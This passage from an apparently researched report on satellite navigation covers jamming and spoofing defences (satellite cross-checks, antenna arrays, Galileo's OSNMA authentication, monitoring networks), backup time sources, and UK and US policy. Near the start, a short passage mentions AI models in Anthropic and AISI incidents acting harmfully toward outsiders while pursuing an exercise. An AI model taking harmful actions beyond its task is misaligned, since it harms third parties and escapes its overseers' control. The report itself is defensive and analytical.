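People who expect AI to increase the number of attackers point first to the market for criminal tools. According to the press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, underground markets now sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires. Defence Online reports that the British government shares this concern. RNTF's *The next major threat to the things you use every day* (2026) reproduces the opening of a newspaper article in which experts warn that satellites could be central to the next cyber crisis.

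The opposing argument is that other obstacles have always mattered more than a lack of skill. An attacker still needs a motive, often needs equipment or physical access, and risks being caught. Thousands of people could already jam satellite navigation signals at an airport, but hardly any of them try to cause a crash.

How much AI matters depends on how many of the people who want to attack are currently unable to:

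number of capable attackers = people with intent × share of them with the ability

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. If it is so easy that 600 of them could already do it, AI can't double the number of capable attackers. If it is so hard that only ten could do it, and AI raises that number to 50, the increase is fivefold. Jamming is closer to the easy case, so the sceptics are probably right about it, but the worry about lower barriers is much better founded for intrusion into well-protected computers, which is closer to the hard case.

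The equation leaves out skilled groups using AI to attack more often, which is what the November 2025 case shows most clearly. This may matter to infrastructure operators sooner than a rise in the number of beginners, because states and organised criminals already have the motive, money and knowledge of particular industries that a beginner with a chatbot lacks.

A lack of motive to cause harm offers less protection against an AI system that acts harmfully itself. Nobody at Anthropic or AISI wanted their models to attack outsiders, and the models were trying to finish an exercise, not to hurt anyone. The physical limits on radio interference still apply fully to such systems, because the agents in these incidents could act only through computer networks and none had a transmitter.

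## Detecting interference and rejecting false signals

A radio attack does harm only when a receiver, or the equipment that uses its output, acts on what the attacker transmits. Defences around the receiver either keep unwanted signals out or detect that something is wrong and reject the output.

### Comparing the satellites with each other

The cheapest check needs no extra hardware. A receiver with more than four satellites in view can calculate a position and then test how well each range fits:

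residual = measured range − range calculated from the position and clock error

The receiver adds up the squares of the residuals. If the total is larger than normal errors would produce, at least one signal is wrong, and the receiver leaves out one satellite at a time until the rest agree. With one constellation, it needs five satellites to detect one bad signal and six to identify it.

A rooftop timing receiver can reject a false signal more simply. Suppose it calculates its clock error from each of six satellites and gets 20, 22, 19, 21, 20 and 320 nanoseconds. It drops the 320 and averages the rest, which gives 20.4. Averaging all six would have given about 70, which is about 50 nanoseconds too high.

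Extra constellations supply more satellites to compare, and extra frequencies may let the receiver keep working when interference affects only one band. NIST recommends both in its draft guide, although it tells American organisations to use foreign constellations only as federal policy allows. If no group of signals agrees, a well-designed receiver marks its output as invalid, and the equipment that relies on it switches to a backup. But comparing signals can't restore those that jamming has drowned out, or detect an error that they all share.

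### Directional antennas

An antenna array can reduce interference before the receiver processes it. In a simple array, two small antennas sit half a wavelength apart, about 9.5 centimetres at the main civil GPS frequency. A signal from directly overhead reaches both at the same moment, so adding their outputs doubles it. A signal travelling along the ground in line with the antennas reaches one half a cycle after the other. The peaks of one output then coincide with the troughs of the other, so the sum is zero.

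A receiver with several antennas can choose which direction to suppress by slightly delaying the antennas' outputs before adding them. It can also estimate which direction each signal comes from. Real satellites are scattered across the sky in known positions, so a signal from the wrong direction is suspicious.

*Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (Marata, Jaramillo-Civill and colleagues, 2025) rates the performance of these arrays as outstanding. However, arrays need several antennas and complex electronics, some are subject to export controls, and they are rarely used outside security and defence. An array also loses the signal from any satellite in the direction it suppresses, and it does not protect against wrong data from the satellites themselves.

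Measuring the total radio power reaching the receiver is a much cheaper alternative. Satellite signals are so faint that the total normally stays steady, and a sudden rise suggests interference. This method detects jamming well but, according to Marata and colleagues, detects spoofing poorly.

### Cross-checks against other instruments

Airliners already carry instruments that work without satellites. Boeing has written software that compares them with GPS, which its engineers Thomas, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*, explain in detail. The software compares:

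- latitude and longitude with a position from the inertial system that GPS has not corrected
- altitude with the barometric altimeter
- date and time with a clock that the software starts at the beginning of the flight and counts forward independently.

It also monitors how many satellites each receiver is tracking, whether the receiver can still navigate, and the uncertainty in its height estimate. When a check fails, the aircraft sends a report to the airline, then further reports every 20 minutes for an hour and hourly after that. Once all the checks have been normal for 20 minutes, the aircraft reports a recovery. Airlines can choose to have the alert relayed to the cockpit.

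The alert informs people but doesn't stop a false position from reaching the terrain warning system. In August 2026 Boeing was still working to certify new receiver software that would block false positions. Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026) reports on JASPER, a planned European Space Agency (ESA) cockpit alert system that would warn pilots of suspicious signals.

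Boeing has collected more than 1.3 million of these reports from over 1,000 aircraft, and they show that current receivers handle interference badly. Among Boeing 777 and 787 flights with symptoms between August 2025 and January 2026, about 28% only lost GPS, and nearly 81% of those landed with both receivers fully recovered. About 31% lost GPS and also had false positions and false dates or times, and only 37% of those landed with both receivers recovered. In these two groups alone, the flights that landed with at least one receiver not fully working made up about a quarter of all affected flights.

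A phone company or a bank can make a similar check with a good clock. The steady clock in the earlier holdover example would take 15 days to drift by 13 microseconds, the size of the GPS error in January 2016. If satellite time suddenly jumps that far, the clock is almost certainly right, and the equipment should switch to holdover.

These cross-checks are only as good as the independent instrument, because the alarm threshold has to allow for that instrument's normal drift to avoid repeated false alarms. With only two sources, a disagreement doesn't always show which one is wrong. A third source can settle it by majority, as long as it doesn't get its time from the same satellites.

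### How Galileo authenticates its messages

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver verify that navigation data came from Galileo unaltered. This is difficult because the satellites broadcast to billions of devices and can't exchange messages with them, and a secret key stored in every receiver would soon leak.

A digital signature avoids the problem, because the operator creates it with a private key and anyone can check it with a public one. But Galileo's signatures take up 512 bits each. According to Simon (2026), in *OSNMA definition, status and future developments*, a satellite sends only 600 bits of authentication data every 30 seconds. Galileo therefore uses signatures sparingly and protects most data with short codes called tags, through a method called TESLA.

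TESLA depends on a one-way function, H, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The operators choose a random secret key, Kₙ, and apply the function again and again:

Kₙ₋₁ = H(Kₙ), Kₙ₋₂ = H(Kₙ₋₁), … , K₀ = H(K₁)

They sign the final result, K₀, so that receivers can trust it, then use the keys in reverse order, starting with K₁. Anyone who has K₅ can calculate K₄ from it, but not K₆.

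Each message then goes through these steps:

1. The satellite broadcasts its navigation data, M, and a tag made from M and a key that is still secret: tag = first 40 bits of F(Kᵢ, M), where F is a standard authentication function.
2. The receiver stores the data and the tag.
3. About 30 seconds later, the satellite discloses Kᵢ.
4. The receiver checks that H(Kᵢ) equals Kᵢ₋₁, which it has already verified. If it missed some keys, it applies H repeatedly until it reaches one it trusts.
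5. The receiver calculates the tag for itself from M and Kᵢ. If the result matches the stored tag, it accepts the data. Otherwise, it rejects them.

(The real formulas also include the time and a few other values.)

The delay makes this secure because only Galileo had the key when the tag arrived, so only Galileo could have made the tag. The receiver therefore needs an approximate time from another source to confirm that the tag arrived before Galileo disclosed the key. For receivers with poor clocks, Galileo also sends tags whose keys it discloses several minutes later.

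Forty bits is short for a security code, but a random guess would have only about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of matching. At one guess every 30 seconds, a match would take about a million years on average.

A satellite that transmits authentication data can also authenticate satellites that don't. The service aims to authenticate at least four satellites in view of any user, which is enough to calculate a position. It also authenticates the correction from Galileo time to UTC, the kind of correction that was wrong in GPS in 2016.

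The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) makes clear that OSNMA can't stop jamming or prevent anyone from transmitting false signals. OSNMA authenticates the orbit and clock data a satellite broadcasts, but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to measure its distance to the satellite. It also wouldn't catch an operator's mistake. If GPS had authenticated its data in January 2016, the faulty correction would still have passed the check because it came from GPS.

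The EU plans a separate service to authenticate the ranging signal, and also plans for Galileo to authenticate the data that GPS satellites broadcast.

### Who uses Galileo's authentication

Development of OSNMA began in 2013. Galileo's satellites began broadcasting it in test mode in 2021, according to Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA*, and the service became operational on 24 July 2025. Many receivers can add it through a software update, but Catalano (2026), in *OSNMA success stories and new support tools*, counted only a little over 20 receiver models with it in February 2026.

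| Users | Adoption in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trucks and buses | About 2 million tachographs, the devices that record drivers' hours. Compulsory in newly registered EU vehicles since December 2025 |
| Timing equipment | Fewer than 20,000 units. A European standard for Galileo timing receivers now includes it |
| Airliners | An ICAO panel has endorsed it, but the formal approval process continues |
| Ships | Its use for navigation depends on a decision by the International Maritime Organization. Romania requires authenticated positions on new patrol vessels |

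Galileo has more than 4 billion users, so the tachographs and timing units together make up about one in 2,000 of these. Catalano says manufacturers are hesitant because the receiver takes longer to get its first authenticated position, battery-powered devices may use more energy, and the service covers only Galileo.

### Monitoring networks

A receiver that checks for interference or false signals protects only its owner. Monitoring networks combine observations from many places, so they can warn other users and help find the source.

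Thomas and colleagues point out that public interference maps rely on indirect evidence from ADS-B broadcasts and generally can't show which model of receiver failed. Boeing's own reports can, and they locate each event by the aircraft's inertial position, which interference doesn't affect. Both methods work only where aircraft are flying.

Ground stations can monitor one area continuously. ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) describes a Norwegian system with stations in Trondheim and Amsterdam that detects and analyses interference in near real time. The Austrian company Dimetor is testing a cheaper approach that uses the satellite receivers already on phone masts and could map interference across a whole country.

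Several stations that pick up the same interference can locate its source by comparing arrival times:

distance to station A − distance to station B = speed of light × (arrival time at A − arrival time at B)

If the interference reaches station A 100 microseconds after station B, the source is 30 kilometres closer to B. That places the source somewhere on a curved surface, and more pairs of stations narrow its position further. The stations need accurate clocks that keep working during the interference.

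*Chasing Lightning* (Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys, 2026) uses arrival times and signal power to trace scores of brief, powerful interference events to a group of Russian early warning satellites. The events have occurred over Europe, Greenland and Canada since 2019. This attribution is much firmer than any published for the North Sea episode of November 2026, but it drew on seven years of data.

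Satellites can also monitor for interference. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) uses satellites that measure ocean winds from reflected navigation signals. Interference on the ground raises the background noise in their measurements. These satellites cover far more of the world than ground stations, which are expensive and work only where they are installed.

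American aviation has less monitoring than this technology would allow. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time, so it investigates only after someone reports a problem. Officials blamed their budget, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*. It also cites interference around Dallas in 2022 that delayed more than 230 departures.

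### What machine learning adds

Traditional detectors compare a measurement, such as signal power, with a fixed threshold. Machine learning detectors are trained on examples instead. Engineers often turn short radio recordings into spectrograms, images that show how much power arrived at each frequency over time, and label each one with the type of interference. A neural network trained on thousands of these images can then classify new ones.

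Detection systems are very accurate on prepared data. In *GNSS/GPS Spoofing and Jamming Identification Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, Ghanbarzadeh, Soleimani and Soleimani (2025) sorted spectrograms into five types of jamming and a no-jamming category with about 99% accuracy, around 5% better than earlier work. Marata and colleagues cite other studies with accuracies of 95% and 99%, but warn that existing systems perform poorly on types of interference missing from their training data.

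Field data support the warning. *Jammertest* is an event in Norway where researchers can study real interference outdoors. *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026) found that a system trained in one area performed much worse in another, where the surroundings, receiver settings and mix of interference were different. Operators who buy such a system should therefore test it at their own site before relying on the advertised accuracy.

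Even real 99% accuracy would be less useful than it sounds, because interference is rare in most places. Suppose that a monitor makes one check a minute, that interference is present in one minute out of every 1,000, and that the monitor is right 99% of the time in either case. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

In an invented example, a single monitor raises more than 14 alarms a day, nearly all of them false. If two monitors must agree before an alarm is raised, and their mistakes are independent, the share of alarms that are real rises to about 91%. Combining several ordinary monitors may therefore help more than perfecting one.

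Machine learning can also help locate a jammer. Phones or vehicles across a city report how strong the interference is, and the system estimates the jammer location that best explains the pattern. The devices can train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central computer, which protects their owners' privacy. Onocoy, a Swiss company, is training AI on spoofed and genuine data to protect its network of reference stations, but it has completed only the first phase. Researchers have done much less work on using AI to remove interference from a signal than on using it to detect interference.

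### Did robust defences already exist in 2021?

Mason and colleagues concluded that the threat of spoofing should not influence decisions about new navigation systems, because "robust means to counter spoofing already exist". They were right that the techniques existed. GPS World had published a survey of effective ones about a decade earlier, and the cross-checks and antenna arrays described in this section use well-established physics.

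Few civil users had signal authentication or antenna arrays in 2021, however. Galileo's authentication was only starting its test broadcasts, and antenna arrays were mostly military. Spoofing then spread through civil aviation, affecting an estimated 41,000 flights in one month of 2024. Boeing's recovery figures date from more than a year later. In June 2026 the manufacturer LITEF was still developing spoofing-resistant receivers, according to Aviation Week's *LITEF Develops Resilient Receiver Against GPS Jamming, Spoofing*.

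Part of the explanation is the scope of RAND's study. According to Inside GNSS's *Washington View*, it covered only domestic civil uses because the Pentagon did not support it. Most of the spoofing has been abroad, but American airliners fly there too, and new equipment for them takes years to certify.

RAND's policy conclusion holds up better than its description of the defences. Both a new navigation system and better protection of the old one would need new receivers, so slow adoption is as much a problem for one as for the other. Mason and colleagues also suggested modest government spending on threat detection. Five years later, GAO's findings about the FAA show that this advice was sound and that the government has not fully acted on it.

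### American guidance

NIST's guide to managing these risks is the main American reference for organisations that use satellite position and time. NIST published the latest final version in January 2023 and a new draft, *Draft Revision of the Foundational Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Profile* (2026), in May, with comments open until July. The draft adds material on senior managers' responsibilities and on risks from suppliers. In it, NIST also asks the public how AI affects the use of these systems.

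NIST recommends that, before anything goes wrong, operators write down how much error each critical application can tolerate, use that as the alarm threshold, and decide how quickly the alarm must reach people. They should also test their backups and choose how equipment will switch between sources, for example by a fixed order of priority or by a vote. During an incident, they should warn everyone who uses their data and keep the raw recordings. Afterwards, they should restore equipment from a trusted offline copy of its settings and check it before reconnecting it.

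CISA (2024) selects priorities from NIST's guide to help federal purchasers specify how resilient a product must be. CISA also lists free software that looks for inconsistencies in a receiver's position, speed and clock. Some of it works with existing receivers without modification, so cost is a weak reason for having no spoofing detection.

All of this guidance is voluntary, and NIST warns that following it may not protect an organisation from every disruption. Europe now requires authentication in new trucks and buses, but a phone company that installs a timing receiver without authentication breaks no comparable rule, even though many more people depend on its clock than on a truck's. The gap between 2 million tachographs and fewer than 20,000 timing units doesn't measure the effect of the European law, because there are far more trucks than infrastructure timing receivers.

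## Backup sources of time and position

A receiver that rejects a false signal still needs another source of time or position. Clocks, cables, ground transmitters, other satellites and motion sensors can each replace part of what GNSS provides, but none can replace all of it. The right backup depends on whether the user needs time or position, whether they move, and how long the outage lasts.

### Clocks and cables

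The simplest backup for time is a better clock, which gives the equipment longer holdover. In November 2026 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) asked suppliers whether they could meet a very strict holdover requirement. RNTF's *RFI* (2026) reproduces the request. The equipment must stay within 30 nanoseconds of UTC through 12 hours without any outside signal. If it starts with exactly the right time and its clock has a constant frequency error, that error must be no more than

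30 × 10⁻⁹ s ÷ 43,200 s ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹³

The clock in the earlier holdover example would be off by 432 nanoseconds after 12 hours, more than fourteen times the limit. Dstl also wants equipment that can find the correct time when switched on during jamming. A clock can't do this alone, because it can only keep time after it has been set.

Optical fibre can deliver the time to a fixed site. The difficulty is that the message takes time to arrive, so the two ends exchange messages to cancel out the delay:

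1. The master clock sends a message at time t₁.
2. The user's equipment receives it at t₂, according to its own clock.
3. The user's equipment replies at t₃.
4. The master receives the reply at t₄.

If the delay is the same in both directions, the error in the user's clock is

offset = ½ × [(t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)]

Suppose the cable is 100 kilometres long, so light takes about 500 microseconds to travel through it, and the user's clock is 2 microseconds fast. The outward trip then appears to take 502 microseconds and the return trip 498. Half the difference is 2 microseconds, so the equipment sets the user's clock back by that amount.

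The calculated offset is wrong by half the difference between the two delays. If the reply takes one microsecond longer than the outward message, the error is half a microsecond. On the public internet, other traffic makes the delays vary by far more than a microsecond. CISA reports that dedicated fibre achieves accuracy better than a nanosecond over tens of kilometres and better than a microsecond over longer distances.

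Fibre can't serve a ship or an aircraft, and a digger can cut it. It also replaces the risk of radio interference with the risk of computer intrusion, which AI already helps attackers carry out. An operator that replaces a rooftop antenna with a network connection therefore has to secure that connection.

### Transmitters on the ground

eLoran uses much the same principle as satellite navigation, but its transmitters are on land. A ship knows that it is at sea level, so it has to solve only for latitude, longitude and its clock error, and needs three transmitters. A fixed site that already knows its position needs only one to get the time.

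eLoran's low-frequency radio waves follow the curve of the Earth, so a few transmitters can cover a country. Inside GNSS's *UK Commits £155 Million to eLoran, Timing and GNSS Monitoring* attributes eLoran's resistance to jamming and spoofing to its high power and the way its signals travel. Land slows the signals more than seawater does, so receivers need a map of corrections to get the best accuracy.

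In December 2018 DHS asked companies how accurate their alternatives to GPS were. According to the replies, eLoran met every timing requirement for American infrastructure, including the 240 nanoseconds that 5G might need. For position, it met only the loosest requirement, which allows errors of more than 20 metres on open water. The government did not check the figures. If they are right, eLoran could keep phone masts synchronised and help a ship cross the North Sea, but it could not guide a port's automatic cranes. It also doesn't measure height, so an aircraft couldn't use it to descend to a runway.

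Other ground systems cover smaller areas more accurately. NextNav's network of city beacons met the requirements down to 1–5 metres. Locata, a system that customers install around a single site, has a claimed accuracy of 10 centimetres. The Broadcast Positioning System, which American broadcasters have developed, would send timing information from existing television towers. The 2018 comparison did not include it.

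### Satellites in low orbit

Low-orbit satellites can deliver stronger signals because they are closer:

received power ∝ transmitted power ÷ distance²

A transmitter 1,000 kilometres overhead produces a signal 400 times as strong as the same transmitter at 20,000 kilometres. The stronger signal is harder to jam and may reach indoors. But a lower satellite covers a smaller part of the Earth and passes out of view within minutes, so continuous coverage takes many more satellites.

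One commercial service, Satellite Time and Location (STL), covered the whole United States by 2018. Its supplier reported that it was, like eLoran, accurate enough for all infrastructure timing but not for most positioning. In November 2026, according to RNTF's *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026), the US Space Force contracted for positioning and timing services from OneWeb, which operates low-orbit communications satellites.

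Low-orbit satellites are a good defence against a fault in GPS and a partial one against jamming. They protect less well against a solar storm, because their signals also pass through the ionosphere. They face more orbital debris than navigation satellites. Many low-orbit satellites use GPS receivers to find their own position and time, and a service that depends on those receivers would eventually fail if GPS did.

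### Navigating without a transmitter

In an inertial system, a small error in measuring acceleration soon becomes a large error in position:

position error ≈ ½ × acceleration error × time²

If the sensor reads 0.0001 metres per second squared too high, the position is wrong by 18 metres after ten minutes and 72 metres after twenty. (This simple formula works only for short periods, and errors in measuring rotation add to the total.)

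Magnetic navigation can correct that drift. Rocks in the Earth's crust make the magnetic field vary slightly from place to place, and the navigator compares measurements along the route with a stored map of these variations. The method works over open sea and at night, but it needs a good map, and the vehicle's engines and wiring disturb the measurements.

Quantum sensors may drift less than mechanical ones. They use lasers to track how clouds of very cold atoms move, and since atoms of the same kind are identical, the measurements should change much less with age. They still can't distinguish acceleration from gravity, so even a perfect sensor would need an accurate gravity map. None of these motion and magnetic sensors provides the time.

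The table compares the main options. The accuracies for eLoran, NextNav and STL are the suppliers' own figures.

| Source | Accuracy | Coverage | Cost to users | Readiness | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local atomic clock | Time only; error grows | Any site | Up to about 1,000 times a basic satellite receiver | In use | A long outage |
| Time over fibre | Better than 1 microsecond, often much better | Fixed sites | Usually a subscription | In use | Cut cable, network intrusion |
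| eLoran | 240 nanoseconds; over 20 metres | A country or region | New receiver | In use in parts of Asia, planned in Britain | Loss of a transmitter |
| City beacons (NextNav) | 240 nanoseconds; 1–5 metres | Cities | Fee and new receiver | In commercial use | Local power cut |
| Television towers | Not in the 2018 comparison | Areas near towers | New receiver | Proposed as a US backup | Local power cut |
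| Low-orbit satellites (STL) | 240 nanoseconds; over 20 metres | National or wider | Fee and new receiver | In commercial use | Solar storm, debris |
| Inertial sensors | Position error grows within minutes | Anywhere | Already fitted to airliners | In use | A long outage |
| Magnetic navigation | Depends on the map; no time | Mapped areas | No settled price | Under development | Poor map |
| Quantum sensors | Should drift more slowly | Anywhere | No settled price | Mostly research | A long outage |

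### Where the backup gets its time

The easiest way to set the clock in a ground transmitter or time server is with a GPS receiver. If GPS fails, a backup built this way works only for as long as its own clock stays accurate enough without GPS, a period called holdover. It also passes any false GPS time on to all its users. CISA therefore specifies that a backup "must not have a GPS connection in its timing supply chain".

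A short test won't reveal a timing system's dependence on GPS. Suppose a supplier disconnects the GPS antenna for an hour to prove that its system is independent. A master clock with a frequency error of 10⁻¹¹ drifts by 0.036 microseconds in that hour, well within a phone network's limit of 1.5 microseconds. The same clock would pass the limit after about 42 hours. A buyer should either run the test for longer than the clock can stay within the limit, or trace the time back to the laboratory that produces it.

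Even national laboratories use GPS to distribute time. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which keeps the UK's official time, supplies accurate signals to three university centres where companies can test equipment. NPL's *National Timing Centre* (2025) explains that the most distant centre keeps its caesium clock in step using a GPS comparison like the one NIST offers its customers. If GPS failed, that clock would stay accurate for a long time but would lose its regular corrections, which is sensible for a research centre but not for the last line of a national backup.

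Two laboratories can compare their clocks without GPS by exchanging signals through a communications satellite. The calculation is the same as for fibre, and the satellite only relays the signals, so it doesn't need an accurate clock. Jamming the navigation frequencies would not stop the exchange, but a severe solar storm might.

### Britain's ten commitments

Britain has announced the most ambitious backup programme in the West. The previous government published a framework of ten commitments in October 2023, and the current government confirmed in guidance in 2025 that it had kept the framework.

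| Commitment | Known position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A national office for PNT | Operating |
| A crisis plan for losing GNSS | Ministers undertook to keep and update an existing plan |
| A National Timing Centre | Two of four planned sites built by March 2025; next phase funded |
| A separate time system for the armed forces | Under development |
| A national eLoran system | Funded, with full service planned for 2030 |
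| Stronger infrastructure, including better receivers, clocks and possible legislation | Work on a standard commissioned |
| A British system to make satellite positions more accurate | Government still assessing options |
| Training in PNT skills | Timing centre to fund training for graduates and apprentices |
| A policy to help the industry grow | Government has consulted and published the responses |
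| Next-generation navigation, including a quantum navigator | Research funded |

The timing centre is the furthest along. NPL led a £62.7 million research phase that ended in March 2025. The centre's design spreads the national time scale across four sites so that it survives the loss of any one. NPL built two of the sites, linked them by fibre and two-way satellite, and tested the riskiest parts of the design.

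Caesium clocks keep the system accurate. NPL's *£180 million investment to strengthen UK's national timing resilience* gives their drift as one second in 160 million years, a frequency error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is 50,000 times smaller than that of the clock in the holdover example. NPL already had excellent clocks, and the main problem was getting accurate time to users. According to ITU's *The UK's National Timing Centre programme*, NPL's existing radio and internet services were relatively imprecise, and its fibre service for financial firms reached only part of the country.

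The next phase is meant to fix this. In March 2026 the UK government announced £180 million for the centre, which will distribute time free by radio, internet and fibre, according to *Cutting-edge timing technology to protect vital services*. The announcement describes two sites sharing signals and gives no date for the other two.

The eLoran system is at an earlier stage. GovConExec reported from an official notice that the government plans a first service by 2028 and full operation by 2030. Vallance said in *Lord Vallance speech at Royal Institute of Navigation* that the system's £71 million would be available only from the financial year starting in April 2026. The UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* describes this as money "to begin work", so the finished system may cost more.

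Ministers intend the eLoran transmitters to take their time from the timing centre rather than from GPS. The government's *UK Space Strategy* (2026) promises to link the centre to the transmitters by 2030 through the TOUCAN project, which uses the two-way satellite method. If the transmitters start operating in 2028, before the link is ready, they will need another source of time that doesn't depend on GNSS.

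A £13 million monitoring system is due to be fully operational by 2029/30. It should detect and locate interference with both satellite and eLoran signals. The government also plans to update the rules on jammers by 2030.

### What £450 million buys

The published amounts don't add up in any obvious way to the £450 million or more that the Treasury has approved for 2025 to 2030:

| Item | Amount |
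|---|---|
| National Timing Centre (£68 million in 2025/26, then £180 million) | £248 million |
| eLoran | £71 million |
| European Space Agency navigation programmes | £59 million |
| Interference monitoring | £13 million |
| Research on sending time by satellite without GNSS | £3 million |
| **Total** | **£394 million** |

The government is also spending £205 million on research into quantum navigation and sensing, which would bring the total to £599 million. The approved figure falls between the totals with and without this research, so it may include part of the research or projects without a published budget.

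More than 60% of the £394 million goes to the timing centre. This is a reasonable priority, because eLoran, fibre and any future British satellite service would all need a trustworthy source of time. The UK government's *UK Space Strategy Technical Delivery Annex* (2026) allots only £5 million to help British companies develop low-orbit navigation, and £900,000 to quantum and AI demonstrators in space.

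King's College London's *Reflections on UK spacepower*, a review of 2025, criticised the programme, saying that "delivery remains thin", and called for a move from policy to capability. The new funding in 2026 partly addresses this. But a phone company that lost satellite time at the end of 2026 would have had much the same fallbacks as in 2023: its own clocks, fibre time if it could get it, and less precise signals by radio and internet.

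That autumn, the national PNT office was still asking who used the old radio time signal, according to RNTF's *UK is asking users about 60kHz time signal* (2026). The government had also commissioned work on a standard for resilient PNT, according to RNTF's *UK Resilient PNT Standard Development* (2026). The standard could matter more than its modest cost suggests, because a regulator can't require resilience until someone has defined it.

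### The American position

The United States has had official plans for a backup for longer than Britain but has built less. A 2004 presidential directive required the Transportation Secretary to develop and maintain a backup to GPS for critical infrastructure. The National Timing Resilience and Security Act of 2018 made the Secretary responsible for setting the requirements for a land-based timing system and giving Congress a plan for it. In June 2026, witnesses told Congress that the country still had no ground-based backup network.

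DHS argued that users should handle short GPS outages themselves. In CISA's 2020 report, it compared GPS with electricity. No utility is perfectly reliable, so a hospital buys a generator, while a shop may close until the power returns. Each decides what backup it needs, and the government doesn't supply it.

DHS accepted that this comparison fails for a very long outage. When the power returns, the old equipment works again. If GPS disappeared for good, users would need a new signal, and new equipment to receive it, before the failure. DHS saw three ways to achieve that: a service at least as useful or economical as GPS, a legal requirement to adopt an alternative, or a new signal that existing GPS equipment could receive. It thought a long outage was unlikely but considered it prudent to prepare for one.

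At a House subcommittee hearing in June 2026, members of both parties agreed that GPS interference was a growing danger, according to IANS's *GPS Attack Could Trigger Economic Catastrophe, US Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Lisa Dyer of the GPS Innovation Alliance, an industry group, said GPS had not had a system-wide outage since it became operational in 1995, and gave its availability as 99.99%. That record doesn't count faults like the timing error of January 2016.

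The witnesses each represented an organisation with a system to promote, and they disagreed about what should replace GPS in an emergency. Sam Matheny of the National Association of Broadcasters promoted the Broadcast Positioning System, which would use broadcasters' existing towers and frequencies. Mariam Sorond, the head of NextNav, called GPS "a single point of failure" and argued for a ground-based network.

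The dispute is sharpest over the changes that NextNav's plan requires to the lower 900 MHz band. Consumer groups and technology companies warned that these changes could disrupt equipment that utilities, public safety agencies, shops, transport operators and farms already use in that band. Their objection is substantial, because a backup that interferes with utilities every day could do more harm than the rare failure it protects against. The broadcasters' system avoids that problem, but it still needs receivers that few infrastructure operators own, and towers whose clocks don't depend on GPS.

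### Asia and Europe

Loran, the older ground-based navigation system from which eLoran developed, covered 70% of the northern hemisphere at the height of the Cold War. Western governments later closed most of their stations because they expected satellites to replace them. Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026) reports that China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have kept their Loran services.

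The article says Loran services reach billions of people, but that probably means people within range rather than people with a receiver, since phones can't pick up Loran. South Korea has a clear reason to want a backup because North Korea has repeatedly jammed its satellite signals. China and Russia also gain a military advantage, because a country with a working backup loses less if satellite navigation fails for everyone.

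The European Union's authentication of Galileo signals would not help if all satellite signals disappeared. The European Space Agency, which is separate from the EU, is working on alternatives. Its Celeste project will use ten satellites to test navigation from low orbit together with existing constellations, according to the UK Space Agency's *Space PNT*. RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026) describes three projects at the agency and a proposal for a Canadian eLoran system.

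European countries could gain from cooperating on eLoran, since its signals cross borders and a ship needs several transmitters to find its position. British officials reported that 14 nations attended an eLoran conference in March 2026. Their attendance shows interest but not a commitment to build transmitters, which would cost much more.

### Who should pay?

One argument for making users pay for backups is that they know what they need. A bank knows how accurate its timestamps must be, and a port knows whether its cranes can work by hand. CISA found that many users won't pay for precision they don't need. For example, satellite-guided farming made financial sense only on farms of at least 200 to 2,100 acres, and 70% of American farms were smaller than 197 acres.

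A government that ignores these differences can build a backup system that nobody uses. New transmitters don't reduce the risk until users buy receivers, and CISA saw no reason to expect wider adoption unless the new service was cheap, offered something extra or was compulsory. A free state service could also drive out companies that already sell alternatives. RAND also doubted the value of a state-funded backup.

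Knowing their own needs doesn't make users consider other people's losses, however. A phone company that loses its network for a day loses some revenue and goodwill, but its customers may be unable to call an ambulance, and a mast with a bad clock can interfere with a competitor's masts. The company has no commercial reason to buy a clock good enough to prevent all of that harm. Many users also don't know that they depend on satellites, so they can't make the informed choice that the argument for user responsibility relies on.

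Responses to a British consultation support some intervention. The UK government's *Positioning, Navigation and Timing Growth* (2025) reports that 55 of the 64 people who answered a question about demand thought there was a viable market for products that work without GNSS. But respondents warned that voluntary adoption was unlikely to spread unless regulation or contracts required it, partly because GNSS is free. Of the 128 respondents, 56 worked for businesses that sell PNT products or services, so support for new rules and state purchases is unsurprising. Their doubts about voluntary adoption are more persuasive, because sellers have little reason to understate demand for their own products.

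The RNT Foundation's slides in *Resilient PNT* list as myths the ideas that the government must build a backup itself and that the market will provide one unaided. A government can also buy a backup service from a company, or require critical operators to keep working for a set time without GNSS and let them choose how.

The best way to fund a backup probably differs between time and position. All American infrastructure could share one accurate time signal, and serving another user costs the broadcaster nothing, so a national time source is a good candidate for public funding. For position, the accuracy users need ranges from centimetres to tens of metres. The state is therefore more likely to choose badly if it pays for a single positioning system, and users should bear more of the cost.

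Even if governments paid for the time signal, operators would still have to buy the equipment that receives it. Trading firms already pay for good clocks because the law limits their timing errors. A similar rule could require phone companies and ports to keep working for a set time without satellites, and let them choose the technology. Britain has started to fund the signal and define a standard, but its 2023 framework committed ministers only to "consider options" for legislation.

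## Setting defensive priorities when attackers have AI

Nobody can say how much AI will help the next attacker. But a phone company or a port can much more easily find out what would happen if it lost its satellite signal or received a false one, and it can often reduce the damage.

### Where dependence enters a threat model

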